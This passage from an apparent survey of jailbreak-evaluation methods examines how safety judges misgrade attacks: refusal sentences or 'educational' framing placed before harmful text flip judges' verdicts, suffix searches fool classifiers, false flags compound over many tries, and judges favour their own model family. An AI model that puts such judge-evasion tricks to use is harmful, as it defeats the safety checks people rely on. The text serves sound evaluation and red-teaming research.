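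Other additions had similar effects. A line presenting the content as educational and defensive flipped 31% of Phi-3.5-mini's verdicts and 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Friendly remarks before and after the harmful text flipped 18% and 47%, respectively. Two people read 80 of the flipped answers and, after settling five disagreements, concluded that all 80 still contained the harmful content. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had misled the dissenting reader, as it had the judges.

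Gao used the classifier's open weights to search for a suffix that would make it answer "No", and flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Target models don't write such suffixes in ordinary answers, so the result is more relevant to attacks that use the judge's score to guide their search. Those attacks may learn to raise the score instead of extracting harmful answers.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found the same weakness in larger judges, all models from 2024 or earlier. They gave 11 judges pairs of answers and asked which was safer, or whether the two were equally safe. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is how much more often the judge preferred the apologetic copy, from −100 to 100, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83, Claude 3 Haiku 67 and Llama-3-70B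 66. Command R Plus was close to neutral at −2, while the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology, scoring −49.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested how much this bias changes comparisons between models. They paired answers from two models, counted how often the judge preferred each model, then added the apology to all of one model's answers and counted again. The preference rate moved by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than 2 points for 9 of the 11 judges. For Command R, it moved by 8 points in the opposite direction. Two judges could disagree about which of two models is safer because one rewards apologies and the other penalizes them.

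Their explanation also shows why a check against human labels can miss the problem. Models usually apologize when they refuse, so in most labeled data, answers with an apology are safe. A judge that has only learned to look for apologies will agree with people on such data. In these experiments, judges that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to the apology. Panels of judges, chosen so that their biases offset each other, did better than single judges but were still sensitive to the apology.

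If a judge's error rate depends on apologies, it also depends on the target model when targets differ in how often they apologize or add warnings. Suppose two models each comply with half of the requests, and one of them opens every compliant answer with a refusal sentence. If Phi-3.5-mini is the judge, the flips in Gao's test would cut its TPR on that model from 0.65 to about 0.40. With an FPR of 0.13 on both models, the expected ASR would be 39% for the model that complies plainly and 26% for the one that adds the sentence. With the HarmBench classifier, the two rates would differ by less than half a percentage point.

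This is the extreme case, because Gao and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant inserted the apologies into the answers themselves. Their figures measure how sensitive a judge is to apologies, but the distortion in an actual table also depends on how often each target model apologizes in answers that comply. Li and colleagues' figures on apologies don't show this, because they describe only refusals. They do suggest an error in the other direction: a judge that relies mainly on apologies to detect refusals would, like the apology-only phrase list described earlier, have a higher FPR on GPT-5.3 than on GPT-4o.

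### Near chance on the answers that judges dispute

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) is the largest audit of judges by target model and attack. It used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The attacks were sending the bare request many times, two suffix searches (one guided by a judge's score), the conversational attack PAIR, and Best-of-N, which retries the request with small random changes up to 10,000 times.

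People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5. Level 1 is an explicit refusal, 2 an indirect refusal, 3 partial compliance with caveats or gaps, 4 compliance with reservations, and 5 full compliance. The researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. Raters judged whether the model had tried to comply and ignored whether the content was correct. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired labelers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful.

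A version of StrongREJECT fine-tuned for judging had already flagged every rated answer as harmful. The paper reports that people rated 1,437 of these answers harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper also states that fewer answers received higher ratings. People therefore agreed with only about one flag in five. The raters disregarded factual errors, so these do not explain the disagreement.

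Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge) on 2,746 of the answers, chosen so that each combination of target and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time on such a set. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to bare requests was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-3-27B. On a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so J was −0.10 on the Llama answers and 0.16 on the Gemma answers. The negative J means that the classifier flagged harmless Llama answers more often than harmful ones.

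Changing the threshold did not help. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over judges, answers from smaller targets were slightly harder to judge than those from larger ones. No attack was hard to judge on every target, since the difficulty came from particular combinations of attack and model. A judge's error rates in one row of a transfer table therefore may not hold in the next.

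The title compares judges with a coin flip, but the researchers measured accuracy only on answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, because most attempts end in refusals and having people label those would have used up the budget. This sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the accuracy figures describe disputed answers rather than all the answers a judge would see in an experiment. For comparison, the HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's 596 answers. The study's figures also can't be used as the TPR and FPR in the formula above, which apply to all of a target's answers. Because the sample excludes real successes that StrongREJECT missed, the study could find inflated success rates but not deflated ones.

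The researchers left out closed commercial models because operators change them without notice and because sending harmful requests often led to suspended accounts. The size of the judge error on these models, which are the usual targets in transfer experiments, is therefore still unknown.

To estimate the effect of false flags, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. A reported ASR of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add back missed ones, so the corrected ASR can still be too low.

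Using more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Restricting the benchmark to the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. But a comparison on those requests covers a narrower set of harms, and its accuracy is higher partly because the researchers chose the requests by that same accuracy.

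### Rare false positives over many attempts

The correction lowers Best-of-N's success rate the most because the attack gives the judge so many chances to err. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) mainly presents a mathematical model of how that success rate grows with the number of attempts, but an appendix compares two judges on the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of the answers, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%.

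Biroli then hand-labeled 500 answers from another run on the same model, without seeing the judges' verdicts. That run used 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests, with one answer to each version. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form. By this standard, only 14% of Granite's flags were right, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. The false flags were not spread evenly across requests. On the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to those requests.

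An error of 1.4% is negligible for one answer per request, but over k tries, independent false flags accumulate by the same formula as real successes, 1 − (1 − FPR)^k. Biroli also estimated the FPR a second way, by adding a constant rate of false flags to the mathematical model and fitting that rate to the data. For Granite, this gave about 0.3% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and about 0.01% on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the chance of at least one false success for a request that the target never actually answers.

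| FPR per answer | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (fitted, Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3% (fitted, Qwen2.5-3B) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% (hand-labeled, 20 hardest requests, Qwen2.5-3B) | 13% | 76% | nearly 100% |

With one try, the judge's fitted error rates on the two models differ by less than a third of a percentage point, too small a gap for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. But over 1,000 tries, the same judge would report a success rate of about 95% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, even if neither ever complied. A comparison that allows many tries therefore needs a judge with a very low FPR on every target, and a validation set of a few hundred answers is too small to establish that.

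The two fitted rates are weaker evidence than the hand labels. The fit assumes that false flags are equally likely on every request, which the labels contradict. The two models were also tested with random changes of different strength, and Biroli labeled answers from the smaller model only. The gap between 95% and 10% shows how quickly a small difference in error rates can grow, but it is not a measurement of these two models.

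Missed successes may have been the larger error in the same data. Both judges had passed 3.8 million of the run's 4 million answers as harmless, and 3 of the 96 answers hand-labeled from that group were harmful. Scaling up the hand labels puts the true share of harmful answers in the run at about 3.7%, with a range of about 2% to 9% because the sample is small. Granite's rate of 4.4% is within that range, but mostly because its errors roughly canceled out. On these estimates, it missed roughly five of every six harmful answers and flagged a similar number of harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier had far better precision, but its rate was less than a tenth of the hand-label estimate, so Granite gave the more accurate total for a single answer per request.

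As the number of attempts grows, a judge's misses and false flags stop cancelling out. A missed success matters little if the attack also produces one that the judge recognizes, but a single false flag records a success on a request the target never answered. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 14% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten flags contain at least one real success 78% of the time. On the hardest requests, only about 2% of the flags that Granite alone raised were right, so ten such flags would contain a real success only 19% of the time. These requests decide the result at high numbers of attempts, because the easier ones have already succeeded, so a person has to read their flagged answers.

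## Judges that share a family with the model they grade

A judge's errors can also depend on whether it belongs to the same family as the target model. Many judges are general-purpose language models made by the same companies as the models under test. If one GPT model grades attacks on GPT, Claude and Llama models, for example, it is related only to the GPT targets.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. Family preference is the same tendency toward answers from other models by the same developer, which usually have similar architecture and training data. A judge may score its own or its family's answers higher because they are better, so high scores are not evidence of bias until someone has measured how good those answers are.

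### Separating preference from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people to measure quality. They collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models of 2024 or earlier, in the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the same nine models scored them too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in words is:

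judge's score = judge's general strictness + (judge's sensitivity × human score) + self-preference, if the answer is its own + family preference, if a relative wrote it + an adjustment for the quality being scored + error

In one illustration, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

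The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-preference, while two older Claude models showed almost none. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings warranted. Most of this gap came from scores for faithfulness, which means whether an answer sticks to the material in the prompt. People saw little difference between the models on faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave lower scores, especially to their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was equivalent to a difference of about 0.02 between their scores. That is small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so it could change which of two similar models scored higher.

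The method depends on the human scores, because the regression can count a real difference in quality as preference if those scores miss it. All three raters agreed 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28, but such measures can be misleadingly low when most answers receive the same score. The estimates were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from a third family.

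*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had each judge choose between its own answer and another model's. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which a majority of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) picks the judge's answer. People checked 100 comparisons and agreed with the majority on 74.

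One of their results shows why a reference is necessary. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of comparisons, while the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%. The reference preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself, although the two judges' figures alone would suggest self-preference.

Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. The smallest model's score may have little to do with favoritism. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answers in half of the comparisons, so if the reference chose them in 8%, random picking alone would give a score of 42 points.

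*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design, in which every judge grades every target. The panel had four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, each judge compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

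The table shows the support each family received, which is the percentage of points it won when a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The last column makes the comparison that seems natural, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the other three.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift, in points | Own family minus other families, same judge |
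|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | about 0 |

Every judge rated Qwen's answers highly, and most rated Yi's poorly, so the last column mainly measures the quality of the answers. Its correlation with the families' overall ability was 0.95. This makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair. The lift compares different judges on the same family's answers, so answer quality cancels out. The lift was positive for all four families and averaged 6.7 points.

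Familiarity may explain part of the same-family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, as text from other families. Adding predictability to a statistical model of the verdicts cut the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, since the same feature could make a text both predictable and good.

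Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which may hide some family preference. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the average lift to 3.7 points, so the size of the lift depends on which judges are on the panel.

### Which way a preference would move a jailbreak score

In these three studies, judges mostly decided which answer was better, whereas a jailbreak judge decides whether an answer is harmful. A preference for the model that wrote the answer could push that decision either way.

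Some rubrics, such as StrongREJECT's, give higher scores to specific and convincing answers. A judge that finds its own model family's writing more convincing would score that family's harmful answers higher, which would raise the attack success rate (ASR). When a rubric instead assesses whether the model behaved acceptably, a judge that is lenient toward its own family would record fewer violations, which would lower the ASR.

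A judge may also be lenient because it shares a policy with the target. If a developer trains its models to treat a certain kind of request as allowed, the target will answer it, and a judge from the same developer may not mark the answer as harmful. This lowers the ASR as favoritism would, but the cause is a different definition of a successful attack. An unrelated judge with a stricter policy could be the one that departs from the study's definition of harm.

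### Two judges and two families

In this invented example, a judge from family X and a judge from family Y grade the same answers from one model in each family. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) from each judge's grades.

| | Target from family X | Target from family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family X | 40% | 30% |
| Judge from family Y | 35% | 33% |

Judge X reports a gap of 10 points between the targets, and judge Y reports a gap of 2. The difference between the gaps is called the interaction:

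(40 − 30) − (35 − 33) = 8 points

A difference in general strictness can't produce this, because a judge that flagged 5 more answers per 100 from both targets would raise both figures in its row and leave the gap between them unchanged. The lift in the crossed panel doesn't carry over directly to jailbreak judging. In that study, every judge had the same number of points to give out, whereas a jailbreak judge can flag any number of answers, so comparing judges on one target mixes preference with strictness.

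The interaction between the judge's family and the graded model's family affects measured transfer. If the attacker tuned the attack on the model from family X, 75% of the success rate carries over to family Y when judge X does the grading, and 94% when judge Y does.

The 8 points show that the judges treat the two families differently, but not which judge is wrong. If people label the answers and find 40% and 30%, judge X is right. If they find 35% and 33%, judge Y is right, and if they find 37% and 31%, both are wrong. The cause may not be family preference, because judge X might be reacting to a style of warning that family Y's models use. An interaction of zero would not guarantee accuracy, since both judges could favor the same family by the same amount.

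Chance can also produce an interaction. Suppose the two judges disagree on 15% of the answers. With 100 answers from each target, the 95% interval around the 8 points extends about 11 points either way, so it includes zero. With 500 answers from each, it extends about 5 points either way.

### What safety evaluations can show

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond properly to 500 prompts involving risks to children. Many of the prompts disguise a request as fiction, professional work or code, as jailbreaks do, and others are messages from vulnerable children. Three of the seven models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also served as the judges, and all three scored each answer.

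The researchers found that judges were more lenient toward models from their own family. They ran a regression on 7,489 single verdicts about five of the models, controlling for each judge's strictness and each target's overall failure rate. The odds that a judge called an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from its own family (a coefficient of −0.350 in log-odds, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). If the judge would otherwise flag 50% of a model's answers, this lowers the figure to about 41%. The researchers had seen no strong sign of this leniency when they first charted each model's failure rate under each judge alone. The effect is hard to see in those charts because differences in strictness and in the quality of the targets are much larger.

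In this regression, "same family" means a judge grading its own answers, because the other two targets, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, had no relative among the judges. The result is therefore evidence of self-preference. The regression does not include human labels, so the judges may have graded their own answers correctly and the others too harshly. It also combines all three judges into one figure, which could hide a judge that grades its own answers strictly. The judges' prompts included similar answers with human verdicts, which may have made them less biased than a judge with only a rubric.

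The ranking of the models held up, as expected with failure rates from 2% to 58%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 failed on 31.9%, 33.1% and 33.6% of prompts. At that level, the estimated leniency would lower a single judge's figure by about 7 points, enough to reorder all three. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues combined the three judges' scores and gave Gemini a weight of only 5%, so Gemini's scores for itself had little influence on the published result.

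*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental health counselors, using simulated clients who try to draw out harmful replies over several turns. GPT-4o-mini judged all eight, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo was from the same family. Because the main results come from one judge, they cannot separate the judge's possible preference for GPT-3.5 Turbo from a real difference between the models.

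Two other features of the design would hide a preference. First, the ASR was between 91.4% and 99.7% for every model, which leaves little room for a preference to show. Leniency of the size found in *CAREBench* would lower an ASR of 94% to about 92%, but one of 60% to about 51%. Second, the system kept revising a conversation, up to five times, until the judge found harm. A judge that was lenient toward a model from its own family would cause more rounds of attack on that model, and these could make up for the successes the judge had missed. The rates before any revision, from 52.9% to 87.3%, would be better for detecting a preference, provided a second judge graded the same conversations.

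None of these five studies measures whether judges favor models from their own family when grading jailbreaks. Bin Safi's comparison of eight judges allows a rough check because two of the judges were related to the targets. The table gives the non-refusal rates under those two judges.

| | Target Qwen2.5-7B | Target Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Judge Gemma-2-9B | 52.4% | 38.0% |

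The interaction is 14.8 points, and each judge recorded more non-refusals for its own family than the other judge did. Such a preference would raise a relative's ASR, the opposite of the leniency in *CAREBench*. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of small judges and one model per family, and Bin Safi did not design the experiment to test for a family preference. The share of answers that the judges called compliant shows almost no interaction (0.6 points), but both judges found so few compliant answers that a preference could hardly have appeared. Volunteers labeled too few answers to show which judge was closer to the truth.

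### Choosing a judge

The simplest remedy is a judge unrelated to any of the models in the comparison, including the source. This is difficult when a table covers most of the large developers. Even a judge from another company may be similar to the models it grades, because they may have learned from the same data. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model on the same data reduced the self-preference of both, presumably because their answers and judgments became more alike. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each answer is to the judge, which could reveal similarities between models from different companies. An unrelated judge can still be inaccurate for other reasons.

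A mixed panel avoids relying on a single judge. Averaging the two judges in the invented example gives 37.5% for family X and 31.5% for family Y, a gap of 6 points, which is correct only if the judges' errors cancel. Targets with no relative on the panel also don't get any leniency that the others receive. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel of four in 18.5% of comparisons. Leaving out each target's relatives avoids this problem, but the targets are then graded by different judges. In the example, judge Y's 35% for family X would be compared with judge X's 30% for family Y, and part of the 5-point gap could come from a difference in the judges' strictness.

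Only human labels can show which judge is right. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose using labeled answers to estimate each judge's preference, then subtracting that preference from the judge's scores. When labels are scarce, they advise sampling answers from the judge's own family separately from those of other families. Human labels also contain errors. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators agreed on 66.5% of comparisons, and in *CAREBench*, pairs of parents agreed on 78% of answers.

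A study with a small labeling budget can have two judges from different families grade every answer, then have people label only the answers on which the judges disagree, without telling them which model wrote each one. Any difference between the two judges' rates comes from those answers, so the labels show which judge is closer to the truth for each family. In the example, the judges disagree on 15% of answers and there are 500 answers per target, so people would read about 150 answers instead of 1,000. Finding errors that both judges make also requires labeling a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

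## Compliance without any attack

Even with a perfect judge, a high success rate on a target model may have little to do with the attack, because the model might have answered the requests anyway. Baseline compliance is a model's success rate on bare requests, meaning those sent without an attack. If a target answers 50% of the bare requests and a jailbreak transferred from another model raises this to 55%, the transfer table shows 55%, although the attack added only five percentage points.

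### How much baselines differ

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how 21 open-weight models, nearly all released before 2025, respond to prompts without any jailbreak attack. They took prompts from four public benchmarks, collected one answer to each, and used Llama-3.3-70B to sort the answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. One benchmark, OR-Bench, has 655 harmful requests and about 80,000 harmless ones that sound risky. The table gives the percentages for nine of the models.

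| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 10.4 |

The first column shows baseline compliance, which ranges from zero to almost 30%. If an attacker tunes a jailbreak on Llama-3-8B and replays it on DeepSeek-R1-7B, even a useless jailbreak would succeed on about 30% of these requests, as long as it left them readable.

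Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the baseline rate of answering harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts but still answered 12% of the harmful ones.

A model's family is not a much better guide to its baseline compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama models as conservative and DeepSeek and Qwen models as permissive, and they find that these tendencies persist across generations. For Qwen, however, "permissive" mostly means that the models rarely refuse harmless prompts. The three Qwen 2.5 models answered at most 0.2% of OR-Bench's harmful requests, fewer than the largest Llama model did. The evidence that families differ in harmful compliance is also weak (p = 0.14), since the test covered only a few generations of each. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline compliance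 of every target model.

Studies also need to measure compliance without an attack on the same requests used in the attack. DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 29.7% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench but gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the toxic prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to another.

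### Requests that break no policy

A high baseline can also mean that the requests were not harmful. In the clearest example, Chu and colleagues sent all 160 of their requests, ten in each of 16 policy categories, to several models without an attack. With one answer per request, the success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, both models from 2023. In some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

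Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out whether the models were really that unsafe. The adult content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. In the political category, they had found only one clear violation among ten requests, and they also read the sample answers from Llama 3, a 2024 model. It refused the one request that clearly violated the policy and answered most of the others with generic advice or asked for more details, so its refusals roughly matched the policy.

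Chu and colleagues described this category as a striking failure because attacks succeeded there more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibits such use. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They also object to comparing categories without matching the difficulty of their requests, which they liken to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

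Harmless requests make attacks look more transferable than they are. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are harmless, and every model answers them. An attack succeeds on half of the other 60 on the source model and on a tenth on the target. Counting the harmless requests as successes raises the attack's success rate from 50% to 70% on the source and from 10% to 46% on the target.

| | Source | Target | Share carried over |
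|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 30 of 60 (50%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 20% |
| All requests | 70 of 100 (70%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | 66% |

Subtracting the baseline removes from both models' counts the 40 successes that occur without an attack. Dropping the harmless requests before the experiment is better, because answers to them don't show whether a jailbreak works.

### Bare requests sent fifty times

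Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks with bare requests, but they gave each attack about 50 tries per request and the bare request one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline with 50 answers to each of the 160 requests. On Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, at least one of the 50 answers succeeded for 83% of the requests. (Their main text names the 7B model, while their appendix names the 13B model for these runs.)

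The best attack in the original study had a reported success rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The best attack adds 57 points over the one-answer baseline of 31%, but only 5 over the resampled baseline, and most of the others do worse than sending the request repeatedly. The 5-point gain is approximate because the two studies used different judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers.

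A small chance per try is enough to produce such a rise. If the model always answered 31% of the requests and had a 2.8% chance of answering each of the others, 50 tries would bring the total to about 83%:

0.31 + 0.69 × (1 − 0.972^50) ≈ 0.83

The temperature of 2.0 is very high, and the bare requests might have scored lower at a lower temperature. A fair control uses the same settings as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes an attack and reports its best result over many tries should show that it beats resampling. They suggest the Best-of-N attack as a stronger control.

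Llama 2 7B thus has several baselines. It answered none of OR-Bench's harmful requests when Al Hasan and Biswas took only its most probable answer. It answered 31% of Chu and colleagues' requests with one try, and 83% of the same requests with 50 tries at a high temperature. A published baseline is useful for adjusting an attack's success rate only if both were measured with the same requests, number of tries, settings and judge.

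### Three adjustments to the same results

Researchers can adjust for the baseline in different ways, and the choice can change which model looks more vulnerable. In this invented example, researchers run the same attack on two target models, using the same 100 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline compliance | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Success rate under attack | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Increase over baseline | 0.40 | 0.25 |
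| Share of refused requests converted | 0.42 | 0.50 |

With a for the success rate under attack and b for baseline compliance, the increase is a − b, and the share converted is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

The share converted is the increase in compliance under attack divided by the share of requests the model refused without one. It is 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42, for model A and 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50, for model B. Model B is more exposed by the raw rate and the share converted, and model A is more exposed by the increase.

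The raw rate gives the chance that someone who uses this attack gets an answer, but it is not evidence that the attack works. It is useful to an operator deciding whether to release B, since a harmful answer does the same damage whether or not the attacker needed a jailbreak.

The increase is how many more requests a model answers because of the attack, so it is the natural measure of how much harm a published jailbreak adds. B already answers half of the requests, so it can gain at most 50 points, while A can gain 95. A small increase may mean that the attack is weak or that the model already answered most of the requests without it.

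The share converted estimates how often the attack succeeds on requests the model would otherwise refuse. It comes closest to measuring how well a model's refusals hold up, and it has no such ceiling. But the formula assumes that the attack never spoils a request the model would have answered. Attacks do spoil such requests, for example when a model translates a request instead of carrying it out. If the attack spoiled 10 of the 50 requests that B had answered, it must have converted 35 of the other 50 to reach 75 in total, so the true share would be 0.70. In this example, B's share is higher than A's even if the attack spoiled some answers. A had only five answered requests to lose, so its share can't exceed 45 of 95, or 0.47, while B's is at least 0.50.

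A more serious problem is that the two shares cover different requests. A refused 95 and B refused 50, and B's refusals probably include the most blatant requests. Suppose A refused everything that B refused. The attack's 40 conversions on A could all come from the 45 milder requests that B answers without an attack. In that case, A still refused all 50 requests that both models had originally refused, while B complied with half of them. If instead all 40 conversions came from those 50 requests, A complied with 80% of them. The shares are the same in both cases, so only per-request results can show which model resists the attack better.

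With 100 requests, both gaps are also uncertain. If the two models' results are independent, the 95% interval is about ±13 points around the 15-point gap in the increases and about ±17 points around the 8-point gap in the shares converted, so the second gap could easily be chance.

The choice of measure matters when the baseline differs, as it does between targets and between source and target. If someone tuned the attack on A and replayed it on B, its raw success rate would be two thirds higher on B, but its increase over baseline would be more than a third lower.

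### Keeping only requests that every model refuses

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by first sending the bare requests to all the models and keeping only the requests that every model refuses. The baseline is then zero for every model, at least on the answers used for filtering, so the three measures are equal, and all the models face the same requests. Bin Safi's comparison of judges started from a set filtered this way.

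In the example, the filter would leave at most 50 of the 100 requests, all of which even the permissive model, B, declines. The results would omit B's greatest weakness, that it answers half of the requests without an attack. They would also depend on the other models in the table. Adding a third, more permissive model would remove more requests and change the figures for A and B, though neither model had changed. Researchers can limit these problems by reporting each model's baseline on the full list next to its results on the filtered one.

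Filtering also keeps requests that the model refused only by chance. Suppose model B always answers 25 of the 100 requests, always refuses 25, and answers each of the other 50 half of the time, for a baseline of 0.50. Filtering with one try per request leaves about 50 requests, 25 that B always refuses and 25 that it happened to refuse this time. If the researchers send those 50 bare requests again, B will answer about 12 or 13, so an attack that does nothing would score about 25% on a set with a supposed baseline of zero. If the attack gets ten tries per request and any answer counts as a success, it would score almost 50%.

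Counting conversions directly has the same weakness. An attack that does nothing, run on all 100 requests, would appear to convert a quarter of the refused ones and turn a quarter of the answered ones into refusals. The formula based on the two averages correctly gives zero, because the chance refusals and chance successes cancel.

Filtering with more tries removes more of the requests that B sometimes answers without an attack. If B answers a request half of the time, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. But a request that B answers 3% of the time has a 74% chance of passing a ten-try filter. If the attack then gets 50 tries, the request has a 78% chance of at least one answer even if the attack has no effect. The simplest safeguard is to resend the bare requests that passed the filter, with as many tries as the attack will have, and report the resulting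 success rate as the baseline.

### Transfer ratios above 1

The transfer ratio in the survey by Xu and colleagues has no term for baseline compliance. It divides the success rate η of a set of prompts on the target by the success rate α of the attack on the source:

γ = η / α

The transfer ratio divides an attack's success rate on the target model by its success rate on the source model. If the source complies with 5% of requests without any attack and the target complies with 50%, an attack that sends every request unchanged has a ratio of 10. Some papers describe a ratio near 1 as nearly full transfer and a ratio above 1 as an attack that works even better on the target, but baseline compliance alone can produce either value.

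Xu and colleagues built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tested them on three targets (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). Three of the 13 attacks had an average ratio above 1: PAIR, FlipAttack and DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. The last column below is the average success rate on the targets divided by the average on the four sources, using the source rates from their main comparison of attacks.

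| Attack | Average on sources | Average on targets | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| FlipAttack | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |

All three attacks did worse on the targets than on the sources. Their average ratios are above 1, probably because a few pairs with very low source rates dominate the averages. DrAttack succeeded on 49.5% of requests with DeepSeek-V3 as the source but on only 2.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the prompts made for Claude succeeded 20% of the time on some target, that pair would have a ratio of 8. DrAttack ranks first of the 13 attacks by average ratio but tenth by average success on the targets.

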